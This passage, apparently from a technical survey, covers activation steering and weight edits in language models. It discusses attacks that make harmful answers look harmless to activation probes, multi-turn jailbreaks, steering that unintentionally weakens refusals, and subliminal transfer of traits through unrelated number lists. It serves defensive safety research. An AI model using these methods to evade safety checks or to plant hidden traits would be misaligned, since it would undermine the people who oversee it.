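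*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes earlier attacks that used gradients to find inputs that produce harmful answers but harmless-looking activations. These attacks defeated leading defenses that read activations. They require access to the model's internals, but Crescendo, using only text, can also make harmful answers look harmless to a probe.

*CLEAR* includes one adaptive test, on Gemma-2-2B, in which the attacker altered activations directly. Attacks succeeded 0 to 18.4 percent of the time against the CLEAR-based defense, depending on the layer, compared with 31 to 54 percent against an ordinary LoRA. This is weak evidence about prompts written to evade the gate, because the defense had an extra step that pulled activations toward those of harmless prompts, and the attacker optimized for a compliant opening rather than a low g.

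### Steering and a LoRA trained on the same documents

Lowet and Kurzeja offer a more direct comparison of the two kinds of edit. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 conversations and stories in which an AI follows the constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its models to have. The documents contained no harmful requests or adversarial prompts. On these, the researchers trained a rank-4 LoRA and a set of steering vectors whose strength varies with the activation:

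h' = h + α max(0, w · h + b)v

They also trained a control version of each kind of edit on documents about doing careful work, then subtracted its effect. This was meant to remove what the edit had learned about the documents' style and format, leaving mainly the values.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B, averaged over three training runs for the two trained edits. The fixed vector is the average difference in activations between harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. The first column averages results over four sets of fixed prompts. The next three columns show results for adaptive attacks, one of which revises a single message and two of which use several turns.

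| Defense | Fixed prompts | Revised message | Crescendo | ActorAttack | Safe prompts refused | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 44% | 99% | 95% | 5% | 46% |
| Safety system prompt | 13% | 26% | 96% | 90% | 10% | 44% |
| Fixed refusal vector | 11% | 4% | 91% | 88% | 15% | 44% |
| Trained steering | 11% | 14% | 84% | 51% | 26% | 38% |
| LoRA | 4% | 3% | 75% | 59% | 24% | 25% |

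Against an attacker who revised a single message, the fixed vector did about as well as the LoRA and had much smaller side effects. The trained edits did better against multi-turn attacks, but at least three quarters of the Crescendo attacks still succeeded. Neither kind of edit was clearly more robust in conversation, since the LoRA did better against Crescendo and trained steering did better against ActorAttack. The LoRA also reduced the model's coding ability far more. Lowet and Kurzeja did not adjust the edits to have equal side effects, so a weaker LoRA might have lost its advantage.

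The results also varied between training runs. Trained steering lowered Crescendo's success rate by 3.5 points in one run and by 28.2 points in another. For both kinds of edit, the run that best resisted Crescendo also refused the most safe prompts, so some of the extra protection may come from a general tendency to refuse. Effects were somewhat smaller and less consistent in three other model families. The attacks adapted to the model's replies, but none optimized against the edits themselves.

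The strength of both edits is adjustable, so an operator could increase it for a user who keeps trying to break the rules, without ending the conversation. At every strength tested, the LoRA balanced resisting multi-turn attacks with answering harmless requests better than the fixed vector did. Trained steering resisted multi-turn attacks better than the fixed vector only at full strength or above, where it refused more harmless requests.

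### Harmless steering can weaken refusals

Steering a model for an unrelated purpose may weaken its refusals. Xiong and colleagues made one steering vector to reduce unnecessary refusals and another to make models answer in JSON, a standard data format. In Gemma-7B, the first cut refusals of harmless prompts from 18 to 1 percent, and the second raised the share of valid JSON answers from 69 to 81 percent.

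The vectors also made the models comply with more harmful requests. The compliance vector raised the success rate of direct requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 2 to 38.5 percent. This is not very surprising, since a vector made to suppress refusals is likely to suppress justified ones too. The JSON vector is stronger evidence of an unintended effect, because it was unrelated to refusal but still raised the rate in Llama-2-7B from 0 to 11.5 percent.

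Adaptive attacks also succeeded more often on the steered models. One attack succeeded 77 percent of the time on the unsteered Llama-2-7B, 95 percent with the compliance vector, and about 89 percent with the JSON vector. The success rates of two other attacks on this model rose by 4 to 14 percentage points, in tests with only 50 requests.

Xiong and colleagues attribute this partly to shallow safety training. Steering changed the probabilities most at the first few tokens, where the model would normally begin a refusal. They also suggest that steering pushes harmful prompts across a boundary into the region of activations that harmless prompts occupy. If w · h measures how strongly the activation h represents a prompt as harmful, adding αv to h changes that measure by α(w · v), which can be negative even if nobody intended it.

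Lowet and Kurzeja's results with control documents suggest that the boundary is only part of the explanation. These documents had no content about values, yet after trained steering or LoRA edits based on them alone, the attacker who revised a single message succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time, up from 44 percent. The control steering directions were almost perpendicular to the refusal vector, and applying the edits in reverse also weakened the model's defenses. If the edits had only pushed activations across one boundary, reversing them should have strengthened those defenses. Lowet and Kurzeja think the edits instead moved the model away from its usual state, which may be the only state in which its safety training works well.

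Operators can reduce the problem by building the vector differently. Xiong and colleagues built one from a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts, and in preliminary tests it kept the intended benefit while weakening refusals less. They also recommend attacking the steered model before release, and again whenever the vector, its layer or its strength changes. For the sycophantic chatbot, the engineer would need to compare how often attacks succeed with and without the frankness vector, even though frankness has no obvious connection to dangerous requests.

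## Turning an activation edit into a weight edit

An engineer with a working frankness vector may still want to put the change in the weights, so that every copy of the chatbot has it and needs no special software. Adding the vector to a bias does this, but the model then adds the same vector for every input. The engineer can also train a copy of the model on text that the steered model writes, calculate new weights from the vector, or apply the vector during training and remove it afterwards. Creed and colleagues had a similar aim when they redesigned stimulation so that brief activity would leave a lasting change in synapses.

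### Training on the outputs of a steered copy

To train on steered outputs, the engineer steers the chatbot toward frankness, collects thousands of its answers and fine-tunes an unsteered copy on them. The copy could learn frankness by imitating the frank answers, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that a copy can learn the steering vector even from text unrelated to the behavior.

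Blank and colleagues were trying to explain subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues had discovered. In the original experiment, a model told to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a copy of the model trained on those numbers began to prefer owls. Blank and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher, with a system prompt that began "You love cats." They removed any list with a possible link to cats, such as a 9 that might refer to nine lives. They then used a rank-8 LoRA to train a student, a copy of the same model without the prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the cat its favorite animal 67.7 percent of the time, up from 2 percent before training.

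The researchers calculated one vector for the teacher's prompt and one for the student's training:

v_teacher = average of [h₀(cat prompt, x) − h₀(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = average of [h₁(neutral prompt, x) − h₀(neutral prompt, x)]

Here h₀ is an activation in the original model, h₁ is the same activation in the trained student, and x is a request for numbers. During training, the student's vector came to point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. In a student trained on numbers written without the cat prompt, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

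Two vectors can be similar without causing the preference, so the researchers tested whether each was sufficient and whether each was necessary.

| Test | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the teacher's vector sufficient? | Replaced the cat prompt with steering while generating the numbers | The student still acquired the preference |
| Is it necessary? | Kept the cat prompt but removed the vector from the teacher's activations | Almost none of the preference transferred |
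| Is the student's vector sufficient? | Steered the original model with it, without training | The preference rose significantly |
| Is it necessary? | Replaced the student's component along the vector with the original model's | Over half of the preference disappeared |

In the last test, the edited activation was h₁ − (v̂ · h₁)v̂ + (v̂ · h₀)v̂, where v̂ is the student's vector scaled to length one. This undoes what training changed along v̂ and keeps everything else. Setting the component along v̂ to zero would have been simpler, but might have pushed the activation outside its normal range. Some of the preference remained after the edit, so the student had learned more than a single fixed vector. Blank and colleagues also found that steering Qwen with the student's vector did not fully reproduce the effect of training.

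### Why a list of numbers can carry a preference

A steering vector affects more than the behavior it is named for. The cat vector makes "cat" a more likely answer to a question about animals, but it also slightly changes which digits the model picks. If the original model has a 50 percent chance of writing 4 next and a 50 percent chance of writing 7, and the vector raises the score of 7 by 0.2, the steered model writes 7 about 55 percent of the time. A student trained on the steered model's lists can lower its loss by moving its own activations along the vector, so the gradient has a small component in that direction. The learned shift also applies when someone asks the student about animals.

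The same reasoning applies to any vector that affects the digits, even a meaningless one. Blank and colleagues confirmed this by steering teachers with random vectors. The students' activations moved in the directions of those vectors, with a cosine similarity above 0.5 within 1,000 training steps. The students acquired a recognizable trait, such as talking like a pirate, only when ordinary steering with the vector could produce that trait.

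Steering the original model therefore helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, how well steering worked correlated with how often the trained student named the animal (ρ = 0.752). Steering never worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not learn to prefer them. Peacocks were a partial exception, because steering worked well but the student needed ten passes through the data instead of two. An engineer can use steering as a check that takes little compute before training, because a frankness vector that does nothing at run time is unlikely to do much once a student has learned it.

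This account also explains why the student must come from the same model as the teacher. In a different model, the cat vector would favor different digits. When the researchers trained Qwen models of four other sizes on the 7-billion-parameter model's numbers, their preference for cats changed by −3.7 to +0.7 percentage points.

The transfer also depends on the training method. With full fine-tuning, students of steered teachers still learned the vector, but more weakly and less consistently. Preferences from a system prompt did not transfer through full fine-tuning in any of the three models tested. Plain gradient descent also failed, even when it reached a similar training loss. The transfer needed an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. Blank and colleagues think that without this rescaling, a few LoRA weights with very large gradients outweigh the weak signal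 along the vector. They report that another group got plain gradient descent to work after tuning, but they could not reproduce that result.

### Calculating the new weights

An engineer can also skip training and calculate a weight change from the vector. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, do this separately for each attention head and each MLP neuron. If W is the matrix through which a component writes to the residual stream, they add the rank-one matrix

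ΔW = λv̂k̂ᵀ

The output direction v̂ is the block's steering vector v, scaled to length one, so the edit changes the component's output only along v. The input pattern k̂ is Wᵀv, also scaled to length one. For an input h, k̂ · h is proportional to v · (Wh), which measures how much of the component's original output lies along v. If an attention head pushes the model toward frankness when a user states a false belief but not when the user asks for a recipe, the edit will strengthen the push in the first case and change nothing in the second.

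The strength λ depends on the component's usual contribution. Let μ be its average input and g the cosine similarity between v and Wμ. Then

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − t, 0) / c

where the engineer's settings determine t and c. With t = 0.2 and c = 0.3, a component with g = 0.5 gets a strength of 1, one with g = −0.35 gets −0.5, and one with g = 0.1 is left unedited. The method thus reinforces components that usually support the behavior, suppresses those that usually oppose it, and ignores the rest.

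Sun and colleagues used this to make Llama 2 7B Chat refuse harmful requests that had adversarial text attached. The refusal rate rose from 49.9 to 88.2 percent, while average accuracy on three ability tests fell from 35.5 to 28 percent. The original model already refused 60.1 percent of borderline prompts that are in fact safe. When they compared the edit with run-time steering at settings that refused about 66 percent of these safe prompts, the edit refused 28 percentage points more of the attacks. On Mistral 7B, however, CAA achieved a similar balance between safety and ability. Full fine-tuning on the same small set of refusals often made the models refuse harmless requests, while a rank-one LoRA hardly changed the models.

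Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, choose the input pattern differently. They split W into a sum of terms σᵢaᵢbᵢᵀ, where bᵢ is an input direction, aᵢ an output direction and σᵢ a positive strength (the singular value decomposition). The edit is αv̂uᵀ, with

u = Σ sign(μ · bᵢ) σᵢbᵢ

For example, let the input directions be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths 3 and 1, and let the average input μ be (2, −1). Then u = (3, −1) and u · μ = 7, so the edit pushes the average input toward the behavior. The signs in the formula guarantee this for any W. When α = 1, the edit has the same overall size as W, so a given α is comparable across layers. An engineer can combine two edits calculated with the same μ, because they add up exactly as their steering vectors do.

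Perin and colleagues tested the method on traits including sycophancy. The table shows how sycophantic two models were, on a scale from 0 to 100, when a prompt encouraged the trait and each method was used to suppress it. Of the methods shown, only task vectors require fine-tuning.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: sycophancy | Llama: MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B: sycophancy | Qwen: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 68.3% | 64.7 | 71.8% |
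| Run-time steering | 53.7 | 68.1% | 10.9 | 71.5% |
| Steer2Edit | 5.3 | 62.2% | 3.7 | 69.4% |
| Training-free task vector | 14.6 | 68.4% | 3.1 | 71.7% |
| Ordinary task vector | 32.3 | 67.0% | 10.5 | 71.7% |

On Llama, Steer2Edit suppressed sycophancy the most but lowered the MMLU score by about six points. The training-free task vectors suppressed it much more than steering did, without lowering the MMLU score. When the researchers suppressed evil, hallucination and sycophancy together on Llama, steering lowered accuracy on grade-school math from 77.1 to 55 percent and still left a hallucination score of 56.2. The combined task vectors brought the hallucination score down to 1.5, with math accuracy at 79.2 percent. On Qwen, however, they lowered the math score by about nine points.

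Both methods produce an ordinary model file that runs at full speed in standard software, but they fix the strength of the edit in advance, as writing a vector into a bias does.

### Steering during training to keep a trait out

Preventative steering applies a vector during fine-tuning to stop the weights from learning a trait in the data. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2025 along with persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract a persona vector from a description of the trait. Like a CAA vector, a persona vector is the difference between two average activations, but the averages are taken over whole answers.

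Suppose a company wants to train its chatbot on customer conversations that are useful but in which the assistant often flatters people. To fit these conversations, the chatbot's activations must reach 5 along the sycophancy vector, and they start at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to raise the activations by 4. If an engineer instead adds 4 along the vector throughout training, the activations are already at 5, so the weights don't need to change to raise them. When the engineer stops adding the vector after training, the activations return to 1. If the engineer adds 6, the activations start at 7, and training changes the weights to lower them by 2. Without the added vector, they are then at −1, so the chatbot is less sycophantic than it was originally.

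Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found this reversal in a small Qwen model trained on "evil" answers. At the start of ordinary training, the gradient pushed activations toward the evil vector, but when they added the vector at a strength of 2, the gradient pushed activations away from it. After training, the steered model's activations extended less far along the vector than the original model's did. In distillation, a student learns the vector that researchers applied to its teacher, whereas here the vector is applied to the model being trained, and its weights learn to counteract it.

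On the most extreme data, preventative steering lowered the trained model's evil score from 91.7 to 33.3 out of 100. Inoculation prompting, which adds a prompt asking for the bad behavior during training and then removes it, did about as well, at 31.6. But when the researchers continued training an already evil model on evil data, preventative steering lowered the final score by 61 points, compared with 0.7 for a set of three inoculation prompts.

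Preventative steering may work partly because the vector accounts for the trait in the data, which lowers the loss and leaves less for the weights to learn. Grant and colleagues found that this can't be the full explanation, because protection kept improving after the loss began to rise. The loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75, but the evil score fell from 63.3 at a strength of 1 to 2.8 at 9. The reversed gradient explains the stronger settings better, but not completely. When the researchers deleted the gradient's component along the vector, preventative steering weakened but still gave some protection.

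An engineer could also project the unwanted direction out of the activations during training. Later layers then can't use that direction to fit the data, and the gradient has no component along it. Deleting that component of the gradient without changing the activations barely helped: the evil score was 89.6 instead of 90. Any benefit from projection would therefore probably come from preventing later layers from using the direction. This may explain why suppressing misaligned activations limited emergent misalignment in the results that Betley and colleagues cite.

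### What preventative steering costs

Preventative steering can block useful learning. Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that a selective defense should let the model learn. Without a defense, 99.4 percent of the trained model's text was in capitals. With preventative steering at a strength of 2, this fell to 50.8 percent, and stronger settings blocked the habit almost entirely.

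Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found that adding an evil vector prevented emergent misalignment very well in supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, however, it could stop a model from learning the task at all, probably because the model has to write its own training answers while the vector is active and may produce too few good ones to reward. The best overall defense they compared was mixing in ordinary examples chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the aligned model did.

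The protection is often partial, and it can have side effects that standard ability tests miss. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on sycophantic data. Training without steering raised the measured traits to between 89 and 100 percent. When they applied the sycophancy vector during training at a strength of 3, sycophancy still reached 59.8 and 76.4 percent in two Qwen models and 27.9 percent in a Llama model. In the larger Qwen model, compliance with one set of unsafe requests rose from 42 to 59 percent, while the success rate of another set of attacks stayed at 48 percent.

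Steering against hallucination had a much larger effect on safety than on hallucination. In the smaller Qwen model, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 72.3 to 4.4 percent, although the model still hallucinated 77.3 percent of the time. Much of this drop may have come from restoring refusals that training on the hallucination data had weakened. MMLU and coherence hardly changed in any of these tests, so checking only those would not have revealed the changes in refusal. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, which makes the smaller shifts uncertain.

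### Steering during training to help a model learn

*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Vyas and colleagues, October 2026) used a similar procedure for the opposite purpose. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns from reference answers that can differ greatly from its own. For each training question, the researchers subtracted the model's average activation on its own answer from its average activation on the reference answer. They shifted the activations slightly in that direction while the model trained on the reference answer, then tested the model without this shift.

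This method raised accuracy on grade-school math from 59.1 percent with ordinary fine-tuning to 64.1 percent in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 80.1 to 84.6 percent in a 4-billion-parameter one. Random vectors made the smaller model worse, so the direction mattered. The benefit grew with the difference between the model's own answers and the reference answers. However, the smaller model got slightly worse at writing code. A Llama model gained only 0.2 points on average across four tasks at the default layer, though other layers worked better on math.

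These gains are surprising because preventative steering suggests that a vector pointing toward the training data should reduce learning. The vector may supply differences in style, leaving the weights to learn the reasoning. But adding a vector again at test time removed the gain, which fits this explanation poorly because the vector should have brought the model closer to its training conditions.

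The researchers also adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. A common algorithm, GRPO, scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same question. If every answer is wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question. A direction that separates correct answers from wrong ones can give these answers different scores. The resulting improvement carried over to new math problems.

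### Whether the new weights keep the vector's faults

A fixed steering vector pushes every input equally, including inputs that need no push. To test whether its weight edits avoid this, *Steer2Edit* replaces the input pattern k̂ with the average input μ, which makes the push much less selective. In Llama 3 8B, truthfulness fell only slightly, from 53.1 to 50.4 percent, but average accuracy on other tasks fell from 62.7 to 25.3 percent. In Gemma 2 2B, the replacement made almost no difference. Responding selectively to the input can therefore preserve much of a model's ability, though not in every model.

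Perin and colleagues compared their weight edit with steering at the same layer over a range of strengths. The weight edit gave a better trade-off between the trait and MMLU score, and they conclude that the advantage comes from putting the edit in the weights. By the rank-one identity, however, software that added α(u · x)v̂ at run time would produce the same outputs, so this can't be the full explanation. The advantage must come from how the added vector varies with the input, or from where and on which tokens each edit acts.

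Because the push now varies with the input, it can also reverse. In the earlier example, u = (3, −1) gives a push of 7 for the average input but −5 for the input (−1, 2), which moves the output away from the intended behavior. Steer2Edit can reverse its push too, but only when a component writes in the opposite direction from usual along v. In a training-free task vector, u depends on the weights and the average input, not on the trait, so a reversal may be unrelated to frankness or flattery.

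Moving the vector into the weights also does not ensure that it works in new settings. Subtracting the sycophancy edit from Llama lowered the trait score from 92.1 to 14.6 on questions similar to those used to build the edit. On separate tests in which users stated their opinions, sycophancy fell only from 95.3 to 92.1 percent for language research, from 91.2 to 88.2 percent for philosophy, and from 83.5 to 75.3 percent for politics.

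It is harder to tell what a distilled student inherits. The student's vector is an average over many prompts, so it doesn't show how much the learned change varies between prompts. An engineer could find out by collecting questions on which the frankness vector fails, training a student on the steered chatbot's answers to other questions, and checking whether the student also fails on the collected questions.
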